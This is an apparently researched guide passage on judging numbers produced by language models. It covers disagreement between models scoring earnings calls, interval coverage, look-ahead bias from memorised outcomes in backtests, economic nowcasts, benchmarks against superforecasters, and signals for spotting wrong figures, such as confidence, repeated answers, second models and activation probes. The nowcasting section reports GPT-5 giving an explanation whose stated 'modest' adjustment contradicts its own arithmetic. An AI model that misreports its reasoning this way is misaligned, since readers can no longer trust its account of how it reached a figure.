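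Some numbers that look like estimates have no agreed true value. An investor might ask a model to rate Marrowby's political risk from 0 to 1. Nobody can look up the answer later, so there is no way to measure coverage or calibration. One can still check whether different models give the same score.

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score, with identical instructions, the question-and-answer sessions of 1,946 earnings calls. Across 13 measures, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the calls was 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.85 for how positive the language was and 0.32 for integrity.

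The retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs in one call. OpenAI's model cited the tariffs and scored the political risk at 0.75. Alibaba's Qwen also mentioned the tariffs but scored the risk at 0.00. The scores differed because only OpenAI's model counted tariffs as political risk. The models' stated confidence did not help identify such cases. When both models in a pair were relatively confident, the average correlation between their scores was slightly lower, at 0.48.

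The worst agreement, a correlation of 0.23, was on a measure with an exact definition. The models had to count specific items, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and divide by the number of words. Their word totals ranged from about a tenth to more than twice the true number. DeepSeek, according to its replies, estimated the total by dividing the number of characters by 4.5. When the researchers substituted the true word counts, the correlation rose to 0.47. Any word processor can supply an exact word count, so this figure doesn't need to be estimated.

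Averaging the seven models' scores made the ranking of calls reliable for 10 of the 13 measures, but made the scores themselves reliable for only 5. An investor comparing Marrowby's political risk with a competitor's should therefore use the same models and wording for both companies, and pay more attention to which company has the higher score than to the exact scores.

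## Numerical forecasts

The model forecast that Marrowby's dividend would reach 14.2 pence next year. No source can confirm that figure today, because the directors will set the dividend only after they have seen the year's results. Even an excellent forecaster could be wrong. By contrast, when a model estimates how much of Marrowby's output one supermarket buys, the true figure is already in the company's accounts. But anyone who writes down a forecast with its date can later compare it with the actual figure.

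A record of scored forecasts takes years to build, so people often test models on past events instead. But a language model may have read about those events in training, and the test may then measure its memory.

### Ranges for events after the cutoff

Qin and Andriushchenko tried to avoid this problem with 1,000 questions whose answers came out between September 2025 and January 2026, after the knowledge cutoffs of all 11 models they tested. One question asked for the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, which was 117.6 million ounces. Each model could search a collection of about 320,000 news articles as often as it liked before giving a 90 per cent interval. These are the results for eight of the models:

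| Model | Coverage of its 90 per cent intervals (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1 |
| Grok 4 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.5 |

Even the best model's intervals missed about twice as often as they should have. The miss rate on real forecasts may be higher still, because some of the questions already had answers. One asked how much climate finance developed countries had agreed to provide each year by 2035. They agreed on $300 billion in November 2024, so a model could remember the answer or look it up.

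Coverage was worst for large quantities. Most models covered more than 80 per cent of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65 per cent of those above 100,000, and several covered less than half. A range for a company's number of customers therefore deserves more suspicion than one for an inflation rate.

Stating the probability in the request helps. GPT-5.4's coverage was 75 per cent when the researchers asked for a 90 per cent interval and 68 per cent when they left the percentage out. Claude Opus 4.6 improved by a similar amount.

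More reasoning had mixed effects. The researchers tested this with some background information but no searching:

| Model | Low effort (%) | Medium effort (%) | High effort (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9 | 71.4 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1 | not available | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 76.0 |

On the same questions, models generally had better coverage with search than without it, especially GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2. But across all models, coverage was about 86 per cent when the model finished after one round of searching and 65 per cent when it took five. This is probably because the model stops searching if the first article nearly answers the question, so the questions that take five rounds are mostly the hard ones. Many rounds of searching are still a reason to treat the resulting range as too narrow.

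### How a backtest can measure memory

A backtest applies a forecasting method to past data to see how well it would have done. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether Llama 3.3, whose training data end in December 2023, can pick shares from news headlines. One step of the backtest might go like this:

1. Take a headline from 28 July 2020, "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients".
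2. Ask the model whether the news is good, bad or neutral for the share price.
3. If the answer is "good", pretend to buy $100 of Kodak shares at the end of that day.
4. Look up what happened next. The shares rose by about 318 per cent the following day, so record a profit of $318.

The model's training text almost certainly includes later coverage of the surge, even though the analyst gave it nothing published after 28 July. Gao and colleagues showed that Llama 3.3 has memorized that the shares rose. The answer "good" may come from the headline or from memory, and the backtest records the same profit either way.

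This error, called look-ahead bias, can make a model with no skill look good. Suppose the analyst uses 100 headlines, and the model has memorised what happened after 40 of them and can only guess at the other 60. It gets all 40 right and, by luck, about 30 of the 60, so its accuracy in the backtest is about 70 per cent. On next year's headlines it has no memorised outcomes to draw on, and its accuracy falls to about 50 per cent.

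Telling the model to ignore everything after July 2020 does not reliably work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried such instructions, as well as hiding identifying details, but the model could still recall the outcomes.

### A statistical test for look-ahead bias

Gao and colleagues test for the bias by checking whether a model's forecasts are better on the days it remembers. For each company and date, they first ask the model to recall whether the shares rose or fell, without showing the headline. The recall score L is the combined probability it gives to "up" and "down" instead of "unknown". They then show the headline and record the forecast F as 1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. Finally, they fit this equation to all the data:

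next-day return = b₁F + b₂L + b₃(F × L) + error

A one-step rise in the forecast, such as from neutral to good, goes with a change of b₁ + b₃L in the return. If b₃ is positive, the forecasts predict returns better where the model remembers more, which suggests that they draw partly on memory.

The researchers used 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023. When the forecast was one step more favourable, the next day's return was on average 0.21 percentage points higher. That difference was 0.067 points larger, or about a third, when the recall score was one standard deviation higher. When the model forecast companies' investment from transcripts of their earnings calls, the corresponding increase was about 12 per cent. Neither increase was statistically significant in data from after the cutoff.

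The test can show that memory contributes to the forecasts, but not how much of their accuracy it explains. A positive b₃ could also arise because a model memorizes days with heavy press coverage best, and headlines may matter more on those days even to a reader with no memory of them. The results after the cutoff can't rule this out, because they include no well-memorized days to compare with the rest.

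Removing the affected forecasts is harder than detecting the bias. In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to do it with membership inference, which uses statistics about a text to judge whether a model saw it in training. After they adjusted for differences between the seven small models they used, the method's AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.54, about the 0.5 that guessing would give. Dropping the weakest model improved a simulated portfolio more than any of their filters did. An earlier version of the paper reported a 49 per cent improvement, partly because it charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to its own.

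The bias may not always be large. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained only on text from before each test date predicted share returns about as well as a much larger conventional model. But this may not hold for the model used in a given backtest, so it is safest to count only the results from after that model's knowledge cutoff.

### Wrong memories of similar events

Memory can also make genuine forecasts worse. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, studied this with probabilities of events, such as election results. The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

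Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The researchers took their questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. They asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to recall the outcomes of 1,300 questions from 2023 and 2024, or to say they didn't remember. The models then gave probabilities for later events. For each later event, the researchers found the ten most similar past questions and checked how well the model had remembered their outcomes.

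Wrong memories were more strongly associated with worse forecasts than missing memories were. Compared with an outcome remembered correctly but with some wrong details, each misremembered outcome among the ten went with a forecast error about 0.02 higher, and each outcome the model didn't remember at all went with one about 0.007 higher. The coefficients for the shares of misremembered and missing outcomes were 0.20 and 0.07, with wide 95 per cent intervals of roughly 0.09 to 0.31 and 0.00 to 0.13. Getting the details right as well made no measurable difference.

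The study is observational, so it doesn't show that recall errors cause bad forecasts. Because it compares models answering the same question, the question's difficulty can't explain the result. But a model that saw little reliable text about a subject might both give wrong figures for its past and make poor forecasts about it. For questions that were still open, the researchers measured how far each forecast was from the market price, and a forecast that differs from the market price is not necessarily wrong.

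The result still suggests a cheap check. Before relying on a forecast of Marrowby's next dividend, the investor can ask the model, without giving it the annual report, for the last five. If it confidently states wrong figures, that is probably a worse sign than "I don't know". (The study used questions about events, not amounts, so this goes a little beyond its evidence.)

### Estimating the economy before the official figures

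Governments publish figures such as inflation and GDP weeks or months after the period they describe. Economists fill the gap with nowcasts, which are estimates of a figure for the current or latest period before its official release. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models with web search make hourly nowcasts of 16 US indicators released from December 2025 to May 2026. The figures had not yet been published, so the models could not have learned them in training or found them online.

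The main comparison was with the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of professional economists. The researchers combined the 16 indicators into one score:

1. They measured how strongly US share prices had reacted to past surprises in each indicator, meaning gaps between the official figure and the consensus.
2. They treated each gap between a model's nowcast and the consensus as a predicted surprise, and converted it into a predicted move in share prices.
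3. They compared that prediction with the actual move, from 5 minutes before the release to 30 minutes after it.

The score is:

(consensus error − model error) ÷ (consensus error + model error)

Each error is the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual moves. The consensus forecast scores zero because it predicts no surprise, and a positive score means a forecast did better than the consensus.

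| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 |
| Bloomberg consensus | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 |
| Auto-ARIMA, which extrapolates each indicator from its own past | −0.118 |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 |

GPT-5's lead is far too small to distinguish it from the consensus, but a tie with professional economists is a good result. The models don't seem to have copied the consensus. Their last nowcasts before a release typically differed from it by 0.42 standard deviations of past surprises, and their nowcasts didn't move closer to it as the release approached.

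Consumer prices and a survey of manufacturers carry 61 per cent of the weight in the ranking. The models did relatively well on production and housing but badly on inflation, where the consensus forecast is rarely off by more than 0.1 percentage points.

The researchers also compared the models with nowcasts from regional branches of the US Federal Reserve by simulating a $1 bet every hour at Polymarket's prices. On consumer prices, the Cleveland branch's nowcast returned 92 per cent and the consensus 44 per cent, while the models' returns ranged from −72 to 11 per cent. On GDP, three of the four models beat the Atlanta branch's nowcast, but none beat New York's. The GDP results come from more than a thousand bets, but all were on a single official figure, and the consumer price results depend on just two releases.

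#### Where the models went wrong

All four models missed sudden reversals. The table shows the three clearest cases, as percentage changes from the month before:

| | Durable goods orders, February | Industrial production, March | Retail sales, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figure | −1.4 | −0.5 | +1.7 |
| Bloomberg consensus | −1.2 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.25 | +0.19 | +0.60 |
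| Qwen3-235B | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-80B | +0.89 | +0.15 | +0.60 |

In each column, the models' forecasts all erred in the same direction, so averaging them would not have fixed the problem. Zhao and colleagues attribute these errors to the models following the recent trend.

Other errors were specific to individual models. Qwen3-235B kept its unemployment nowcast at 3.9 per cent for two months while the actual rate was 4.3 to 4.4 per cent, apparently because it relied on an old figure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 put GDP growth at 4.24 per cent when the consensus was 2.8 per cent and the official figure turned out to be 1.4 per cent.

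GPT-5 also gave short explanations of its nowcasts, and the researchers checked the arithmetic in a later set of them. About 93 per cent of the calculations were correct, but in 70 per cent of the explanations that contained both a calculation and a forecast, the two differed. In one, GPT-5 started from quarterly GDP of $24,066 billion, added growth of 1.3 per cent to get about $24,379 billion, and then "shaved" this to $24,050 billion because of mixed signals in the economy.

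The multiplication is right, but 1.3 per cent was an annual rate. One quarter's growth at that rate gives only about $24,144 billion. The adjustment, described as modest in GPT-5's answer, then took the forecast slightly below its starting point. A reader can spot both problems by comparing the final number with the first one, and nothing in the explanation supports an adjustment of that size.

A team of agents produced better nowcasts than a single agent in July and August 2026. The team, which was built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and included a researcher and an independent verifier, scored +0.020, while the same model working alone scored −0.080. The team stayed closer to the consensus, departing from it by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.97 for the single agent. It also picked the right direction for 54 per cent of the surprises, against the single agent's 38 per cent.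 Two months of releases is a small sample, but it is still true that departing from a good consensus helps only if the departures are in the right direction often enough.

### Comparison with skilled human forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast events about as well as the best human forecasters. ForecastBench is a public test that compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, the performance of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

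The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares improving models with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself says the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

A contest on the forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem because people and bots forecast in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. People still took the top four places when everyone was ranked individually. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading another Metaculus contest on 20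 August 2026. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best people.

Some of these scores depend heavily on information given to the forecasters. On part of ForecastBench, they see the current prediction-market price, which is already a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 scored worse than that price, and that none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

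An investor who asks ChatGPT or Claude about a dividend is using a general model, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts such models about six months behind these specialised systems. Next year's dividend may be many months away, whereas the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly short-term, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. ForecastBench has also mainly tested probabilities of events, so parity with superforecasters doesn't yet show that a model's 90 per cent intervals are sound. The institute planned to add questions about ranges of values in autumn 2026.

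### What to ask about the dividend

The investor can first make a forecast without the model. Suppose Marrowby paid 13.5 pence last year and usually raises its dividend by about 5 per cent. That gives 13.5 × 1.05 ≈ 14.2 pence, so the model may have just extended the trend. That forecast is reasonable in most years, but it fails when the company cuts its dividend, which is when the investor would lose most.

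A better request asks for the probability of a cut as well as a range:

> Forecast Marrowby's total dividend per share for next year. First give the last five dividends, with the source of each. Then give the probability that the company cuts its dividend, a median, and a 90 per cent range with a 5 per cent chance on each side. Say what news would change the forecast most.

The model's answers should be consistent with each other. A 15 per cent probability of a cut conflicts with a range of 13.8 to 14.8 pence, because that range leaves only a 5 per cent chance of a dividend below 13.8 pence. If analysts publish forecasts for Marrowby, the investor can compare the model's median with theirs and ask for the reason for any large difference. Conformal adjustment can widen the range if the investor has enough past forecasts for similar companies, provided the model made them before the dividends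 were known.

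## Detecting a wrong number without knowing the right one

Checking a figure against a source, a calculation or a later outcome takes time, and a bank that gets thousands of figures from a model can't check them all. It would help to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. Researchers have tried six main signals:

| Signal | What the user needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | The reply | A few words |
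| Token probabilities | The probabilities behind the reply | Almost none |
| The model's verdict on its own answer | The probabilities behind a second reply | One short reply |
| Repeated answers | The replies | Often eight or more replies |
| A second model | Another model | One or more replies |
| A probe | The activations, and past answers already marked right or wrong | Almost none after training |

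### Stated confidence

The simplest approach is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that the percentage it gives is just more text, because models learn how people express confidence and not how often they are right. That seems true of small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right.

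Some larger models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and give the probability that each answer was right. It graded the probabilities with the Brier score, where lower is better.

A model that always states its average accuracy, a, as its confidence gets a Brier score of a × (1 − a), which is a useful baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 got 76 per cent right, so stating 76 per cent every time would have scored 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182. It scored 0.103, which is better, so its confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.213, about the same as the 0.212 it would have got from repeating its average. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, far worse than its baseline of 0.247.

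A quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model can easily distinguish these from calculations, so its confidence may be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when all the figures are of one kind. Stated confidence also doesn't reveal an error that the model hasn't detected. If it reads Marrowby's revenue from the wrong column, it can state the wrong figure as confidently as the right one.

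### Token probabilities and the model's own verdict

Token probabilities measure how likely the model was to produce the text it wrote, so a digit with a low probability is suspect. This signal is weaker when the model writes out its working. After the line "−0.0944 × 100 =", almost any model will write −9.44 with high probability, even if it used the wrong revenue figure three lines earlier.

For the model's verdict on its own answer, a program shows the model the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probabilities of the two replies:

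P(True) = probability of "True" ÷ (probability of "True" + probability of "False")

If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, P(True) is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This method is limited because the model checks its own answer with the same gaps in its knowledge. If it hasn't learned that a formula needs a correction for distance, it is unlikely to detect that the correction is missing.

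*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested a similar kind of self-assessment. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, wrote 12 solutions to each problem and then scored them from 0 to 10. Choosing the highest-scoring solution beat choosing the most common answer on only one of seven tests, by 0.1 percentage points.

### Asking the same question again

Self-consistency is the share of a model's answers that agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Checking it can reveal figures that the model picks almost at random, like the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

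Models often repeat the same wrong answer when asked a question many times. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers that 53 people on a graduate computing course collected by asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times. On difficult science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of cases, and 48 per cent of those consistent answers were wrong. GPT-4.1-mini was that consistent in 62 per cent of cases, and 36 per cent of its consistent answers were wrong.

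Answers can easily agree when there are only four options, and some of the agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions. The same researchers also used problems from a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Agreement predicted correctness better on these problems in all six comparisons, probably because wrong numbers seldom match by chance. This is encouraging for checking figures, but a tempting wrong number, such as last year's revenue, can still come up every time.

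Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well several detectors find errors that repeat. They asked four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, trivia and science questions, and sampled 15 further answers to each. They then compared errors that came up every time with errors that varied:

| Detector | AUROC on errors that vary | AUROC on errors that repeat |
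|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Disagreement among repeated answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes on the model and on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Of the first three signals, agreement across repeated answers is the best at detecting errors that vary from one answer to the next and the worst at detecting errors that repeat. Its AUROC on repeated errors can fall below 0.5 because those errors agree perfectly, while the model's answers vary on some questions it gets right. The detector then ranks the errors as more likely to be correct.

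Larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, gave far fewer wrong answers that changed when the question was asked again, but about as many that stayed the same. If this trend continues, asking again will catch a shrinking share of errors.

### Asking a second model

A different model may not make the same mistake. Liu gave the same problems to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three open models from different companies. All four agreed on 85 per cent of the problems in a mathematics test, and 99.5 per cent of those answers were right. On graduate-level science questions, only 77 per cent of unanimous answers were right.

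The 77 per cent is less alarming than it looks. It comes from about 26 unanimous answers, six of which were marked wrong, and Liu examined all six. Two were right but in an unexpected format. In a third, the models gave 1,900 kilojoules per mole where the answer key had the same quantity per gram. Two others concerned the source of an absorption line and the naming of a molecule. The only clearly wrong number was in a question about a particle accelerator, where all four models calculated 2,500 revolutions but the key had 3,536.

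Liu also gives a formula for how often this should happen. If s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most tempting wrong answer, then for M models:

chance that all agree on that wrong answer = chance that all M are wrong × sᴹ

Suppose each of four models is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on 0.2⁴ = 0.16 per cent of questions. But the errors of models from different companies had a correlation of 0.47, which raises the chance to about 6.4 per cent under Liu's formula. The four would then give the same wrong answer 0.4 per cent of the time if s is 0.5, and 4.2 per cent of the time if s is 0.9. All models are prone to reading from a neighbouring column or dropping a minus sign, so s may well be high for figures taken from tables.

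Using a model from a different company helps only a little. The correlation was 0.52 for models of different sizes from one company and 0.68 for repeated answers from one model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that models acting as judges share errors about as much across companies as within one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models shared more errors.

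Tan and colleagues used open-ended questions and found much less overlap between models' errors. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6 per cent of cases. Questions about figures are usually open-ended too, so checking a figure with a second model is probably more useful than the multiple-choice results suggest.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project in which the team tried a second model only to save money, and its output exposed a mistake they had accepted. The paper sensibly concludes that disagreement between models is a strong reason to check an answer, but that agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

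*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) passes one model's answer to a second model and measures how improbable the text is under the second model, which doesn't have to solve the problem itself. The method needs token probabilities only from the second model, so an open model can check a closed one.

### Reading the activations

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested whether probes can find the errors a model makes while appearing confident. Three open models answered about 6,100 questions on extracts from large US companies' filings. Each question required a calculation, such as a percentage change, and the models wrote out their steps. Wang then sampled eight more answers to each question the model had got wrong, and to each of a random selection of those it had got right, and called the original answer confident if all eight matched it.

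| Model | Right (%) | Confident (%) | Wrong, as a share of confident answers (%) | Best output signal on confident answers (AUROC) | Probe on confident answers (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70 | 82 | 23 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 36 | 15 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68 | 72 | about 20 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The output signals were token probabilities and P(True). Even a classifier trained to combine them reached only 0.54 to 0.65 on the confident answers.

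The probe works in three steps:

1. It takes the activations two-thirds of the way through the model's layers and averages them over all the tokens of the answer. The result is a list of about 4,000 values.
2. It multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results.
3. It converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

Wang trained the probes on answers already marked right or wrong. When splitting the data, Wang kept all questions about the same document together, so that no probe was tested on a document used to train it.

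An AUROC of 0.77 sounds well above the 0.5 of a coin toss, but 0.5 is the wrong starting point. In an 800-question pilot, Wang trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random parameters, which had learned nothing. The probe still reached 0.625, because the text itself contains clues to which answers are wrong. Measured from about 0.63, the probes' gain on confident answers was between 0.07 and 0.14. (The comparison is rough, because the pilot was not limited to confident answers.)

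A probe applied to the activations before the model had written anything scored 0.70 to 0.73 on the confident answers. No answer existed yet, so much of the signal probably reflects how hard the question is.

The probes' advantage also depended on the type of error:

| Type of error | Share of confident errors (%) | Probe (AUROC) | Output signals combined (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right inputs, wrong calculation | 38–53 | 0.70–0.74 | 0.50–0.56 |
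| An input missing or wrong | 27–38 | 0.66–0.76 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Wrong sign | 11–12 | 0.74–0.81 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Wrong scale | 3–4 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.68–0.73 |

Most of the remaining errors were replies that gave no figure. The study provides little evidence about unit errors, because its marking accepted answers that were off by a factor of 100 or 1,000, to allow for percentages and for figures in thousands or millions.

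A probe works less well on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. Wang also used 1,138 simpler questions about tables in annual reports. When a probe trained on one set was tested on the other, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and it usually did worse than the output signals. A bank would therefore need marked answers for each kind of task. Even probes trained on the simpler questions had no clear advantage on them for two of the three models, partly because there were so few confident errors.

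*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that output confidence detected errors better than probes did in all six models it tested with more than 410 million parameters, including Qwen2.5-7B. This conflicts with Wang's results less than it seems to, because it concerns errors in general, while the evidence for probes comes from confident errors. Over all answers, Wang's probes also had only a modest lead on the harder questions and none on the simpler ones, and for Llama-3.1-8B, agreement among repeated answers did better than the probe.

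### How many errors a review would catch

The practical use of these scores is to decide which answers a person should check. Qwen3-8B got 30.1 per cent of Wang's questions wrong, so 1,000 answers would contain about 301 errors. Suppose the reviewers start with the answers that the probe rates most suspect and recognise every error they see:

| Answers reviewed | Errors caught | Errors left | Error rate among answers not reviewed (%) | Errors caught by random review |
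|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81 | 220 | 24 | 30 |
| 200 | 135 | 166 | 21 | 60 |
| 300 | 175 | 126 | 18 | 90 |

With 200 reviews, the probe more than doubles the number of errors caught, and two out of three reviews find an error. P(True) would catch about 111 errors and the combined output signals about 114. But 166 of the other 800 answers, more than one in five, are still wrong, so a low suspicion score is a poor reason to trust a figure.

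The benefit varied between models. At the same 20 per cent level of review, the probe caught 44 per cent of Gemma-2-9B's errors, against 38 per cent for the combined output signals. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose answers vary more, both methods caught 38 per cent.

### Why probes do better on simple addition

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, got much better results than Wang. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, additions such as 327 + 471 and read its activations at the equals sign. They trained one probe to predict the first digit the model was about to write and another to predict the first digit of the right answer. If the two predictions differed, the detector reported an error. Most versions of the detector were right more than 90 per cent of the time.

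The second probe worked even when the model was about to write the wrong digit, so the activations apparently contained at least some information about the right answer. The probe doesn't seem to have computed the sum itself, because probes could recover the two numbers from early layers but could predict the answer well only from late ones.

The detector was still between 80 and 90 per cent accurate on word problems that needed only addition and had each step written as an equation. When Sun and colleagues asked the model to redo the steps that the detector flagged, the model corrected at most 12 per cent of the errors that the detector had found.

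Wrong answers are harder to detect in questions about company filings than in addition. An addition prompt fixes the numbers and the operation, so only the sum can be wrong. With a filing, the model also has to choose the row, the year and the formula. If it takes revenue from the wrong year and divides correctly, it may never have computed the right answer, so a probe would have no right answer to compare with the one the model gave. The addition detector also had an easier task because it judged only the first digit and always read from the same place.

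Half of the additions in the test were wrong, which makes 90 per cent accuracy look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose a better model gets 20 of 1,000 sums wrong, and the detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of both the right and the wrong answers. It flags 18 of the 20 errors but also 98 of the 980 right answers, so only about one in six flagged answers is wrong.

### Checking whether accounts add up

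Figures in company accounts have to agree with one another. For example, assets must equal liabilities plus equity. A consistency check needs only the accounts, unlike the checker that traces an agent's numbers to its result files. Panda tested this on the original accounts of 43 large US companies and on 62 versions with one figure altered, mostly by 0.5 to 20 per cent.

Seven of the fourteen language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, reported an error in every set of accounts they saw. They therefore "found" all 62 altered figures, but their reports didn't help distinguish the altered accounts from the correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, classified all 105 sets correctly.

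The arithmetic behind the false alarms was mostly right. In Cisco's accounts, GPT-4.1 added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The shortened accounts left out the other current assets that made up the difference. The instructions may have encouraged this mistake by giving the models a checklist of simplified relationships. Panda did not compare prompts across models, so other instructions might produce fewer false alarms.

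Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was also partly due to the way the test was made. Some altered figures were recognisable by their decimals, such as $534.66 million in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures, the model found 79 per cent of them, still without a false alarm.

An ordinary program that checked 15 fixed relationships raised no false alarms and found 32 of the 62 errors. On the full collection of altered accounts, a version with 30 relationships found every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts. A spreadsheet that tests a few relationships that must hold exactly is therefore a good first check. If a model reports a further discrepancy, the next step is to check whether the accounts leave out a line that explains it.

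Figures can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. For example, if a model copies last year's whole column by mistake, the figures will still add up.

### Comparing a figure with similar ones

A figure can also look wrong beside comparable figures. Xie, Jacobson and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-based Scientific Literature Analysis Using Peer Context Outlier Detection*, group papers by the similarity of their text and flag any whose result is far from those of its neighbours. The distance between two results is:

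D = |result − neighbour's result| ÷ (largest result − smallest result)

Dividing by the range lets the same rule work for wavelengths and for percentages.

One test used 168 synthetic papers in six fields, a quarter of them corrupted. The method flagged 53 papers, of which 42 were corrupted. In a larger test within computer science, it found 49 of 50 corrupted papers. It did worst in physics, where only two-thirds of the papers it flagged were corrupted, probably because similar papers there can use different methods and correctly get different results.

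These tests were easy. The false values were three to five times outside the normal range, so simple upper and lower limits would have caught many of them. The papers were also synthetic, and the errors were planted rather than a language model's own mistakes.

Comparing Marrowby with other food producers would catch revenue of £412 thousand or an operating margin of 75 per cent. It would miss last year's revenue of £386 million or an invented customer share of 35 per cent, because both are ordinary figures for such a company. It would also flag correct figures from companies that really are unusual, which are often the ones investors care about most.

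### Closed models

Outsiders can't read the activations of models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the companies' interfaces don't return token probabilities either. Outsiders are left with asking the model how confident it is, asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers, or checking the figure with other models.

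Hayes and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate whether an answer is right without access to the internals of the model that wrote it. They trained it on answers from seven models, and it reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new answers from the same seven. It also worked on thirteen other models without further training. Some of its success may come from recognising hard questions, as Wang's probe apparently did before the answer began. If so, it would help less in choosing between five equally obscure figures about Marrowby.

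Developers can read their own models' activations, and according to Wang some probes already screen live traffic for safety. But Wang checked answers from models with at most 9 billion parameters, and Tan and colleagues from models with at most 14 billion, so these results don't show how well probes would find wrong figures in a leading model's answers. Researchers could learn more by repeating Wang's experiment on the largest open models.

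The evidence on output signals is also some months behind the latest models. The newest models in ConfidenceBench are Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Ding's main results are for GPT-4.1, which came out in 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that alone doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier to spot.

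## Deciding how much to rely on a number

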